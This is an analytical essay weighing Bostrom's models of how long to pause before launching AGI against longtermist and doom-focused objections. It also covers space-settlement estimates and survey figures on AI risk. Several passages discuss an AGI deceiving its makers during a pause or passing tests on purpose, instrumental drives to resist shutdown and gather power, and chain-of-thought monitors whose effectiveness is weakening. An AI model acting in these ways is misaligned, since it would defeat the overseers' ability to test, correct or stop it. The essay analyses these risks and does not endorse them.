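Bostrom concludes that none of these changes overturns the basic result, which is fair within this range. But in every row people launch at a risk of extinction of at least 15%, about the chance of rolling a six with one die. Anyone who finds that unacceptable will have to reject something all the rows share, such as the death rate or the decision to count only years of life.

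### Why Bostrom would pause late

Safety research will probably advance unevenly. Before AGI exists, researchers must work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have an AGI, they can examine it, run it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, a "safety windfall", followed by slower gains as the easier problems run out.

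He illustrates this with invented rates. For the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year. The rate is 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. The first 1.3 years cut the risk by nearly half, for example from 50% to 26%. At the 5% rate, the next five years cut the remaining risk by about a quarter. So it is often best to stop waiting when one of the fast periods ends. If AGI is five years away and research removes 5% of the risk a year until then, the best pause is about nine months for a risk of 20% today, 1.3 years for 50% and 2.2 years for 80%.

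If someone could also choose when AGI arrives, the best choice in the same scenario, with a risk today of 20% or 50%, would be to have AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. The launch would come 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. Five years of early research would remove 23% of the risk, whereas 1.3 years with the finished system would remove 48%. With a risk of 80%, there would be no reason to hurry. Bostrom's motto for this approach is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to slow down before using it widely.

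The argument for speed depends heavily on the windfall, and Bostrom gives reasons to expect one but doesn't measure its size. It also depends on researchers being able to study the system safely. In his models, an AGI can kill everyone only when people launch it. He acknowledges that there may be no single launch, and thinks the same reasoning would apply to a gradual launch. But if an AGI could escape or deceive its makers during the pause, reaching AGI early would bring forward some of the danger along with the windfall.

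Tests could help people decide when to end the pause. Bostrom models a case in which the new system's risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk, and a system with a risk of r fails with probability r. By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass would lower that estimate to about 24%, and a failure would raise it to about 64%.

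When tests are available, the best plan is a rule for responding to their results instead of a fixed launch date. Bostrom finds that such a rule does better than a fixed pause in all eight of his scenarios, although it never raises expected utility by more than 3.6%. In some scenarios people launch earlier on average because good results reassure them, and in others they launch later. He notes that the tests are worthless if the people in charge ignore the results.

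The tests are also of little use if a dangerous system can pass them on purpose. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its aims or its intelligence, and says that signs of such awareness are already appearing in AI systems. In Bostrom's model, a system with an 80% risk fails four tests out of five. If it could recognise a test and behave well, researchers would learn almost nothing from a pass, and might launch sooner because of it.

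Death rates could also change before launch. Near-AGI systems might help people make new bioweapons or start wars, and Bostrom thinks a sudden change for the worse is more likely than one for the better, since new medicines take years to reach most patients. If the death rate doubled once AGI was available, the best pause would be shorter. If doctors found a way to stop ageing without AGI, people could wait longer. If AGI were available now with a 50% risk, stopping ageing would, in one scenario, lengthen the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to almost 15 at a discount rate of 1.5%.

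Some readers complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though it would greatly change his answer. Bostrom replied that longevity medicine has advanced slowly so far, but that AI short of AGI might speed it up, and he took this as another reason to put any pause as late as possible. He still gave no probability, so his main results apply to a world in which AGI is the only way for most people now alive to escape an ordinary lifespan.

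### How a pause could go wrong

Even if a pause would be good in theory, governments and companies might carry it out badly. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm.

Restricting AI development might push it underground, to less cooperative countries or to less scrupulous companies. If governments exempted national security, development might move into the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk that someone would use AI to seize power. Countries that signed a treaty might cheat, or fight over accusations of cheating. The campaign for restrictions might itself convince governments that AI is a decisive weapon and make them race harder to develop it.

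A pause might also make AI more dangerous later. If chips and algorithms kept improving while large AI projects stood still, AI could suddenly become much more capable when the pause ended, and society would have had no practice living with the intermediate systems. If the pause lasted long enough, people might be able to build dangerous AI on home computers, where nobody could control it. Meanwhile, the world would remain exposed to the dangers of existing AI and to other threats that better AI might have reduced.

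Pushing for an early pause also carries political risks. If an early pause seemed to achieve nothing, people might refuse a later, more useful one. If nobody heeded the warnings and no disaster followed, those who gave them would lose credibility. Badly designed rules could burden safety researchers with paperwork. AI companies might band together defensively and sideline those researchers, some campaigners might turn violent, and a recession could make people more hostile to one another.

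Finally, a pause might never end. Enforcing it could require a powerful system of control, which might push the world towards totalitarianism. Or people might keep finding reasons to wait, even if they meant to go ahead eventually.

Bostrom admits that campaigns for a pause could do good even if they failed, for example by bringing more money into safety research. He gives no probabilities for the harms he lists, and some of them could not happen together. For example, a ban cannot both drive AI development into other countries and stop it for ever. His list is therefore more useful for designing a pause than for arguing against one.

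It also matters who pauses. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading company uses its head start for extra safety work. This needs no new authority and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but brings more of the dangers he lists. An international ban with good inspections might prevent secret military projects, but it would be the hardest to lift.

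Bostrom's preferred option is difficult because leading companies are, by his own account, only a few months ahead of their competitors, while many of the pauses in his models last 1.3 years or more. A single company could use the first few months of the windfall but would have to launch, or let others launch, before the rest arrived. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could agree to stop large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle. "Slow to berth" may well depend on such an agreement, which governments would probably have to prepare before AGI existed.

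### Wanting humanity to continue

The most common objection is that Bostrom leaves too much out. When he posted the paper on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that people now alive want more than years of good life. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. A person-affecting view could include all of these wishes, since existing people have them, but Bostrom's models include none of them.

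Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He said he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more complicated view and is worth studying separately. He argued in the paper that the effects of love within families may roughly cancel out, because parents might want a later launch for their children's sake, while children might want an earlier one for their parents' sake. He set aside the wish that the world should not end, leaving it for a separate analysis that he has not written.

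The argument about families works only if people care about each relative separately, but many also want some of their family, or some of humanity, to survive. If a woman dies of old age while waiting for AGI, her grandchildren can carry on, but if a launch goes wrong, they die with her. A model that adds up years of life leaves out this difference because it treats eight billion separate deaths the same as eight billion deaths at once.

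Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to risk everything for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that voters and governments care far more about present citizens than about people who may live thousands of years from now, and that philosophers often work out what follows from a theory without accepting it. Both replies are reasonable, but Habryka made a good point in response to the first, that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

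Even a modest concern for future generations makes the best delay much longer. Another reader reran the timing model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety work removing 10% of it a year, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from 18.6% to about 6%. The best delay was now at least four years in every case in Bostrom's table. His argument for haste therefore depends on people giving almost no weight to future generations.

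Some readers also objected that Bostrom counts a failed launch as immediate death, when an AGI, or the people who controlled it, could instead keep others alive in misery. If that failure were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the highest acceptable probability of failure would fall from 97% to 49% when the choice is between launching now and never. Bostrom also mentions that a misaligned superintelligence might leave many people alive, which favours launching, and he says the tolerable probability of misalignment could plausibly be as high as 100%. That follows only if the survivors' lives would be good enough, and he doesn't model what those lives would be like.

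### A risk to everyone or the death of many

In a footnote, Bostrom says that P(doom) could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch. In the models, a 30% risk that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 30% of people. One reader thought this undermined the whole argument. Killing 97% of humanity would be an improvement in life expectancy if the remaining 3% then lived slightly more than 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call that monstrous. Yet a 97% risk of extinction looks even worse to anyone who cares about the future, since in the first case the surviving 3% could rebuild.

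Bostrom gave three answers. First, the simplest model measures only life expectancy, and the later ones take more into account. Second, killing people in a lottery may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, even if the same number die. Third, a lottery produces extreme inequality between the dead and the survivors, which some people object to even when everyone had the same chance.

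The first answer is weak because the later models also treat the two cases alike. At a risk of 18.6%, they imply that a launch certain to kill more than a billion people would be acceptable. The second is stronger, since most people think killing is worse than failing to save. But a company that launches an AGI with a known chance of killing everyone is doing more than letting technology advance, and many people would apply the rule against killing to the company too. The third is a real reason to prefer a shared risk to a lottery, but the wish that somebody should survive is a reason against sharing the risk. The objection doesn't refute Bostrom's arithmetic, but it shows that a gain in life expectancy isn't enough to make a launch permissible.

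### A model or a recommendation

Häggström has long admired Bostrom and found the paper shocking. He calls the restriction to existing people a kind of "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom answer charges of recklessness by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and leaving the one about future generations for later, when humanity may not survive until then. He also complains that the paper never mentions consent, and doubts that ordinary people want what they should want according to the models. He expects that most would think it mad to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000.

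Häggström worries most that powerful people may take the paper as advice. He singles out Amodei, who already wants to move quickly and might find encouragement in it. Kulveit similarly feared that people would remember the surgery comparison and the motto but forget the assumptions. Bostrom states in the paper that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". When Kulveit raised the matter, Bostrom conceded that people might well quote the paper that way, and said that keeping to a careful message had never been his strength.

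Häggström is right about the presentation. The abstract compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery without explaining how much depends on leaving out future generations. But he makes the results sound more extreme than most of them are. He mentions that an immediate launch is sometimes optimal in the models even at a 95% risk of extinction. In the basic timing model, this happens only when safety research achieves nothing, and with a 3% discount rate the best choice in that case is never to launch. For someone who puts the risk at 50% and expects safety work to remove a tenth of it each year, the optimal wait in the basic model is more than nine years, much longer than any pause an AI company has proposed.

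## The case for putting safety before speed because the universe could be settled

Bostrom's 2026 models include only people now alive, whereas his better-known argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) includes everyone who might ever live. That argument leads to nearly the opposite advice, that we should make the future safe first, even if that takes a very long time. He was writing about technology in general, but the argument applies most strongly to AGI, which might kill everyone but might also do the engineering needed to settle space.

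### What a second of delay costs

The argument starts from the energy that stars give off, most of which is permanently lost without being used. An advanced civilisation could use it to support living beings. Bostrom considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies around our own, and takes it to contain about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. Much more might be within reach, but a larger region is more likely to include places that someone else has already settled.

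Bostrom gives two estimates of how many lives these stars could support. The lower one assumes ordinary human bodies, with ten billion people around an average star. The higher one assumes digital minds, and since a star's energy might power 10⁴² calculations a second and a human brain does perhaps 10¹⁷, each star could run 10²⁵ minds at once. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay loses as many lives as the stars could support at one time.

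| | Human bodies | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Lives around each star | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁵ |
| Lives in the supercluster at one time | 10²³ | 10³⁸ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | More than 10¹³ | About 10²⁹ |

Even on the lower estimate, each second of delay loses more than a thousand times as many lives as there are people on Earth. The higher estimate is very speculative, and Bostrom took its figure for a star's computing power from an unpublished manuscript. He rejects an even higher estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives a century because it assumes that a civilisation could use all the wasted energy.

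He also assumes that these lives would be worth living. He thinks this is a modest assumption, since people commonly believe that present lives are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could presumably provide at least tolerable conditions. Finally, he takes the impersonal view. Standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, accept it. People who care about friendship, beauty or noble character can accept it too, provided they don't give less weight to one person's good because many others are well off or because it comes later.

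So far the argument seems to favour haste, because settling the universe one second sooner would add 10²⁹ lives, far more than any charity could save.

### Why the argument turns towards safety

Bostrom thinks haste is a mistake because a civilisation that destroys itself can't settle the universe. Suppose a settled future would last a billion years and be worth the same amount every year. Delaying it by a year would lose one billionth of its value, while an existential catastrophe would lose nearly all of it. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would therefore save a hundredth of that value, which is as much as ten million years of delay would lose.

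The exact figure is higher, because a delay costs something only if humanity survives to feel the loss. If waiting raises the chance of survival from 50% to 51%, the longest delay worth accepting, d, is given by

0.50 × 1,000,000,000 = 0.51 × (1,000,000,000 − d),

which makes d about 19.6 million years. When only present people counted, a year's delay had to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 of a percentage point. Here it needs to lower it by one part in a billion, which is about eight million times less. Partly because of this turn, writers now often use the phrase for the loss from never settling space, and not for the loss from settling it late, according to an online entry on *Astronomical waste*.

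The result of this calculation depends on how long the future would last, not on how many people would live in it. Multiplying the population by a trillion makes a year's delay and a catastrophe each a trillion times worse.

| How long the future would last | Delay worth accepting for one percentage point less risk |
|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 100 years |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years |
| 1 billion years | 10 million years |

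The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that a typical species lasts about a million years, and that the Earth should remain habitable for about another billion years. So someone who thinks people will never leave the Earth can still accept that safety should come before speed. Settling space matters more when we compare existential risk with other problems, such as poverty, because it would make the future much larger. It could also make the future longer, since the other worlds would survive a disaster on one of them.

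The conclusion is much more sensitive to discounting. At a discount rate of 3%, a year's delay reduces the future's value by 3%, so lowering risk by one percentage point justifies only about four months of delay. Bostrom says his argument can tolerate some discounting, but the rate would have to be tiny. Even at one ten-thousandth of a percent a year, the acceptable delay falls from ten million years to about 10,000. Ord defends a rate of zero. He argues that people seem roughly indifferent to when others receive benefits, even if they want their own soon, and that people deserve equal treatment whenever they live. These are good reasons not to discount a future person's well-being, but they do not settle whether it is a loss if that person never exists.

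### How long the wait should be

This argument doesn't justify waiting ten million years, because safety researchers would run out of useful work long before then, and nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might destroy civilisation in the meantime. In 2021 Damon Binder published a simple model of how long to wait, which compares the continuing risk from other dangers with the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. Bostrom summarises the model in a footnote.

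The same idea works with the falling risk from Bostrom's timing model. Let h be the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, and assume that a successful AGI would end it. The chance that humanity survives both a wait of t years and the launch is

S(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt)).

This chance is highest when the risk of the launch has fallen to

p* = h/(h + r).

The table assumes, as before, that safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The values of h are invented.

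| Yearly risk from other causes | Launch when AI risk falls to | Wait if AI risk starts at 20% | Wait if AI risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.7% | 7.9 years | 16.6 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 51 years | 59 years |

Bostrom's basic model, which counts only people alive today, gave waits of eight months and 9.4 years, with launch at a risk of 18.6%. Counting future generations lengthens the waits to decades unless the other dangers are severe. The waits would be shorter if safety work stalled before the risk was low enough to launch, because further delay would no longer reduce it.

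If settling space requires AGI, pausing its development forever would itself be an existential catastrophe, because it would permanently limit what humanity can become. Suppose a pause would cut the risk from AI from 20% to 15%, but had a one in ten chance of becoming permanent. The chance of a good outcome would fall from 80% to 76.5% (0.9 × 85%). Someone who puts safety first so that humanity can settle the universe therefore has a strong reason to want a pause that can be lifted.

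### What changes if only present people count

Bostrom already noted in 2003 that the argument works differently for utilitarians who take the person-affecting view. On that view, if nobody now alive will live to see space settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person in the world. That would be a huge disaster comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outrank everything else.

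But Bostrom thought it overconfident to give less than about a 1% chance that some people alive today would live that long. A way to stop ageing might arrive in time, and they might then live for billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds. Even a small chance of such a life could be worth a great deal, unless extra years and abilities soon lose their value, and he saw no clear reason why they must. People alive today would therefore have to balance speed against safety.

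The 2026 paper works out that choice in numbers. It departs from Bostrom's earlier work in emphasis rather than in what he thinks each view implies. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he already held that concern for present people favours speed, as the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 27* records, and in 2026 he still cites the 2003 paper for the point that very long delays can be best on the impersonal view. But the 2003 paper dealt with present people only in its last part, while the 2026 paper is entirely about them. Bostrom admits that a matching analysis from the impersonal view "might never get done".

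Anyone who gives some weight to both views has to decide how to combine them. If they simply add together the values each view assigns, the impersonal view will nearly always determine the result, because it counts so many more lives. Bostrom suggests that the person-affecting view might instead be one group in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which moral theories bargain and vote. A theory could not win there just by assigning the largest value to an outcome. Bostrom does not work out what such a parliament would decide about AGI.

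### Whether machines could reach other galaxies

The largest estimates hold only if someone can reach other stars. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), who both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when Bostrom directed it, describe in *Eternity in six hours* how a civilisation could send machines to billions of galaxies. They use a method they call exploratory engineering, asking what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. They assume people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does, including reproduction and intelligence, and automate any task a person can perform.

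The project would start by collecting energy. Robots would take Mercury apart and turn it into mirrors and solar collectors around the Sun, beginning with one square kilometre of solar panels. Each batch of collectors would power the mining of material for the next, so the work would speed up as it went. It would take only 31 years, with most of the planet dismantled in the last four.

The collectors then power electromagnetic guns, which launch small probes. Each probe carries a machine that can build copies of itself from the rock it finds. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest a mass of 30 grams for this machine, by comparison with an acorn, which weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak that makes more acorns. Their upper limit, from an older and much more cautious design, is 500 tons. The probe flies straight to another galaxy, slows down with a rocket, lands on a planet or asteroid and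 starts to copy itself. Its copies build new collectors and set off for the galaxy's other stars.

| Launch speed, as a share of the speed of light | Rocket used to slow down | Farthest distance, in light-years | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 4.0 billion | 116 million |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 7.6 billion | 762 million |
| 99% | Antimatter | 13.3 billion | 4.1 billion |

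With the 30-gram machine, even the version that needs the most energy would use only six hours of the Sun's output. With the 500-ton machine, it would use up to 11,400 years' worth, which is still a very short time compared with the age of a galaxy.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider the rockets and the dust between galaxies the weakest parts of the design. To slow a 30-gram machine from half the speed of light, a fission rocket must weigh about 31 tonnes at the start. Halving the exhaust speed would square the ratio of starting mass to final mass, raising the starting weight to about 31 million tonnes. A magnetic sail, which slows a craft by pushing against a galaxy's magnetic field, might avoid the problem, but Armstrong and Sandberg leave such methods out of their estimates.

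At 99% of the speed of light, a speck of dust weighing little more than a billionth of a gram would hit an unshielded probe with the energy of a grenade. About one probe in 31 would survive the longest journey, so Armstrong and Sandberg send 40 to each galaxy. With ten times as much dust, their formula would require more than 700 trillion probes per galaxy, and they say it would be hard to leave even our own small group of galaxies. But the formula requires only one or two probes, even with that much dust, for a galaxy a hundredth as far away. That distance is about 130 million light-years, which is enough to cover the Virgo Supercluster. The claim about billions of galaxies therefore depends heavily on how much dust there is, while Bostrom's estimates require a much shorter journey.

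Another reason for doubt is that no other civilisation seems to have reached us. Civilisations that set out five billion years ago at the highest speed could have reached us from any of 388 million galaxies. The absence of visitors may mean that technology has some limit that Armstrong and Sandberg have missed. This is only weak evidence against their design, because the absence would be explained equally well if intelligent life were extremely rare, in which case most of the universe is still empty.

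### Human bodies and machines

Many of the best-known doubts about settling space concern human bodies. In *A City on Mars* (2023), the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith point out how little anyone knows about pregnancy and childhood in low gravity, or about long exposure to radiation in space. The soil of Mars contains toxic chemicals called perchlorates. Settlers would also have to recycle nearly all their air, water and food. When eight people tried this for two years in the 1990s in Biosphere 2, a sealed building in Arizona, they ran so short of oxygen that outsiders had to pump more in. The Weinersmiths do not rule out settlement, but they recommend much more research before a large, well-prepared attempt, which fits the case for patience.

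Sending machines avoids some of these difficulties but not all.

| Difficulty | Would it also stop machines? |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy and childhood in low gravity | No |
| Recycling air, water and food | No |
| Radiation | Possibly, since it damages electronics, but machines could carry spares and repair themselves |
| Lasting for millions of years between galaxies | Yes, unless they can repair themselves or stay inert |
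| Surviving collisions with dust | Yes, at very high speeds |
| Slowing down on arrival | Yes, though a lighter craft needs less fuel |
| Building copies from raw rock | Yes, and nobody has built a machine that can do it |

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, similarly thinks that journeys between groups of galaxies would take very impressive engineering and would be particularly hard for "flesh-and-blood humans". He adds that, however good the spacecraft, settlers' values might drift so far from those of the people who sent them, over such distances and times, that a very different civilisation took over.

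These difficulties cast doubt on Bostrom's lower estimate, which he calls the most conservative because it doesn't require digital minds. It assumes that ten billion people will live around an average star, which would require solving all the biological problems in the table. The higher estimate avoids those problems but assumes that computers can have lives worth living. If either assumption fails, the other estimate may still hold, but neither is a safe minimum.

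### What the expansion of the universe takes away

The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies will eventually recede too fast for anything to reach them. Ord calculates that a signal leaving today could reach only galaxies now within 16.5 billion light-years. That is about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can observe. After about 150 billion years, our descendants could not travel beyond the 55 galaxies of our own group.

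About three galaxies pass out of reach each year, or one part in five billion of the total. Losing 1% would take about 50 million years, and losing 20% about a billion. If the value of the future depends on how many galaxies people reach, a year's delay is worth it whenever it improves the chance of success by more than one part in five billion. The speed of the spacecraft matters more than how soon they leave, because at a tenth of the speed of light they could reach only a thousandth as much matter as at the speed of light.

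Bostrom's picture of suns burning unused may also overstate how much is lost by delay. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light. Matter falling towards a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light, so a civilisation that learned to use this process would have lost relatively little from the starlight it missed while waiting. These figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, and Ord notes that some evidence calls that model into question. If the universe's expansion did not keep accelerating, the limits would be different.

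### When progress brings the end closer

Bostrom's arithmetic assumes that the future ends on a fixed date, so a civilisation that starts a year late loses a year. Ord examines what happens if that date can move. He represents the value of each year as the height of a curve, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. He then supposes that every kind of progress, including moral and political progress, jumps ahead by one year.

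If the end stays where it was, people skip one year like the present and gain one more year like the last. If the end also comes a year sooner, they skip a year like the present and get nothing in return. Let v₀ be the value of the present year and v₁ the value of the last. The gain is then

v₁ − v₀ if the end is fixed, and −v₀ if it moves.

Suppose the present year is worth 1 and humanity's last year would be worth 1,000. Advancing progress by one year would gain 999 if the date of humanity's end stayed the same, but lose 1 if the end also came a year sooner. That loss would become a gain only if the present year had negative value.

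The death of the Sun or an asteroid impact would come at the same time however fast humanity progresses. Faster progress could bring forward other endings, such as nuclear war, exhausted resources, the slow decay of institutions, or an invention that kills everyone soon after its discovery. Ord does not say which kind is likelier. In a shorter account, Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he complains that most discussions of progress never raise the question. Historians can show that progress has made lives better, but we cannot learn from that evidence whether it will also shorten humanity's future.

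Even if the date when the future ends is fixed, a longer future increases the gain from reducing existential risk but not the gain from a one-year advance. If the future lasts a billion years and each year is worth 1,000 units, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth ten billion units. That is about ten million times the gain from the advance, the same ratio that Bostrom found.

A lasting increase in the speed of progress could be worth much more than a single jump. But Ord suspects most such increases would have happened eventually, in which case causing one early is again only an advance. Progress might also protect people from natural disasters, but he doubts this is enough to justify speeding up progress in general, because the natural risk of extinction is small and progress seems to have created larger risks.

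If AGI kills everyone, building it a year sooner takes away a year of life and gains nothing. If it goes well and the future ends at a fixed date, building it a year sooner adds a year of a much better world. If AGI would also protect humanity from other dangers, building it sooner reduces the time people are exposed to them, which is why the best waits in the table above were shorter when those dangers were greater.

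However, some kinds of progress can be advanced relative to others, which Forethought calls "differential progress." Ord points out that if advancing everything together would be bad but advancing some parts would be good, then advancing the remaining parts is probably even worse. Advancing alignment research by a year and advancing AI capabilities by a year could therefore have opposite values, although both would count as progress in AI.

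## The case against building AGI

Most opponents of AGI would welcome progress in alignment research while AI capabilities stood still. But they oppose AGI for different reasons, which need separate answers. Solving alignment would address the concern of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect people to lose control of AGI, but not the fear that an obedient AGI would reduce ordinary people's power, or the view that safer kinds of AI could bring most of the same benefits.

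### From training to extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares begin the argument of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with how companies make AI. Engineers train an AI rather than writing its behaviour line by line, as they do with ordinary software. They take a network of billions of adjustable numbers and give it a task, such as predicting the next word of a text. A computer then shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the answer. After enough repetitions the network becomes very capable, but its makers cannot tell from the numbers why it does what it does.

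Companies then train the network on long, difficult tasks. To succeed, it has to keep finding ways around obstacles, so training strengthens whatever makes it do so. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the AI comes to "want" things in the sense that it keeps finding ways to get them, whether or not it feels anything. A chess program likewise "wants" to protect its queen, because it keeps finding moves that do so.

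Some opponents of building AGI expect it to pursue the wrong goals, because many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. Evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, and it gave them a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People later invented sweeteners that satisfy this taste without supplying energy, and contraception, which lets them have sex without reproducing. An AI trained to be helpful might similarly end up pursuing something that only accompanied helpfulness in training, such as signs of a user's approval. Once it had the power to produce those signs in other ways, it might no longer need the user.

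Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gather resources, to avoid being switched off and to stop people from building a rival. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. A superintelligence that acted on these reasons could kill everyone without hating them. For example, its factories and power stations might spread until their waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable.

Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers could not learn from a failure with superintelligence, as they usually do from failures, because it would kill everyone. Safety methods can be tested only on AI too weak to do that, and they must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough. In the book's online supplement, under the heading *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, they doubt that any team, however careful, could build superintelligence safely with "anything like modern methods".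 They add that companies often profit from cutting corners, citing Volkswagen and Boeing, which remained giants after the emissions scandal and the 737 MAX crashes.

The comparison with evolution is one of the weaker parts of this argument. Engineers can, to some extent, inspect the systems they train, choose training examples deliberately and correct mistakes they foresee, none of which evolution could do. The last step, from alien goals to extinction, is also uncertain. The Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that cared about people even slightly could spare them and give up almost nothing. Yudkowsky has replied that a billionaire doesn't give a stranger money merely because he would hardly miss it. The same share of a $200 billion fortune would be about $90. He is right that an AI would need a reason to make even a tiny sacrifice,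 so a great deal depends on whether training leaves it with any real concern for people.

### Amodei's objection and Häggström's answer

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), his companion to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei compares powerful AI to a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He thinks a national security adviser would call it perhaps the most serious threat ever. Such a country might attack on its own initiative, help terrorists or make some ruler all-powerful. Even a peaceful one might put everyone else out of work.

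But Amodei rejects the claim that AI will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity. In a passage that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. He thinks they assume an AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up many humanlike motives from the human writing they are trained on. He also says that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often neat stories about its behaviour turn out to be wrong.

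Yudkowsky answers that the number of goals makes no difference, because a superintelligence that wanted both paperclips and staples would be as deadly as one that wanted only paperclips. A reader of the LessWrong version, *on the adolescence of technology*, explained that if some desires are easier to satisfy than others, nearly all resources end up serving the one that is hardest to satisfy. An AI that wanted a museum, a forest and as many paperclips as possible would build the museum, plant the forest and use the rest of the universe to make paperclips.

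This is a good answer to what Amodei wrote about narrow goals, but he could make a better argument. The AI in the example keeps its forest. If one of its many desires were for people to live well, it could also satisfy that one with a small share of its resources, and humanity would survive, although most of the universe would be used for something else. So the variety of motives that models learn from human writing could matter a great deal, provided that they include concern for people themselves and not just for an imitation of people.

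Häggström accepts that AI is complicated, but objects that Amodei appeals to his own authority where he should give reasons. He argues that if long laboratory experience has shown Amodei that the pessimists' predictions will fail in ways that are good for humanity, Amodei should explain how. Häggström also finds it odd that Amodei accuses pessimists of sounding like science fiction while planning a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

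Häggström's argument is stronger. If AI is too unpredictable for anyone to foresee disaster from first principles, no one can foresee safety that way either. Amodei's point does count against the view that disaster is nearly certain, which Yudkowsky and Soares come close to claiming, but it is much weaker evidence that the danger is small.

Amodei accepts a more moderate argument, that intelligence, persistence and poor control are together enough to make AI dangerous. This argument doesn't depend on predicting exactly how things would go wrong. He also doubts that many AIs would keep one another in check, because companies train them in similar ways, perhaps from only a few underlying models, so they might all fail at once. He proposes better training, research into what happens inside the networks, openness about problems, and laws that begin by requiring such openness. Yudkowsky and Soares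 note that he puts the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe at 10% to 25%. They think anyone who believes that should be begging world leaders to end the race.

### Estimates and evidence

AI researchers as a group also take the danger seriously. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023, covering 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some respondents for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with wording that varied between groups.

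| What the question asked about | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 10% | 19.4% |

These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered each version, and few can have had a precise figure in mind. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and they answered three years ago, when AI was much weaker. The question also combined extinction with disempowerment, so none of the figures is an estimate of P(doom) as Bostrom uses the term.

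Forecasters who considered extinction alone gave lower figures. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions, so it is hard to know which group to trust. The surveys show that experts as well as outsiders worry about the danger, but they can't establish whether the risk is nearer 1% or 20%.

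There is better evidence about how well people control existing AI. To align a model, developers typically train it towards answers that people or other AIs rate highly, or that score well against written principles. This rewards whatever looks good to the judge, which may include mistakes the judge misses. Developers test the result, but only in situations they think of, and the model may behave differently in others.

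They therefore also watch AI agents at work. A monitor, often another language model, reads an agent's actions and its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes down before it acts, and can block an action that looks harmful. This works only if the reasoning reveals what the agent is doing. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of whether it still does, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The study used tests of leading models before their release to track the properties that make agents easy to oversee. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. The researchers also say that alignment "is not solved".

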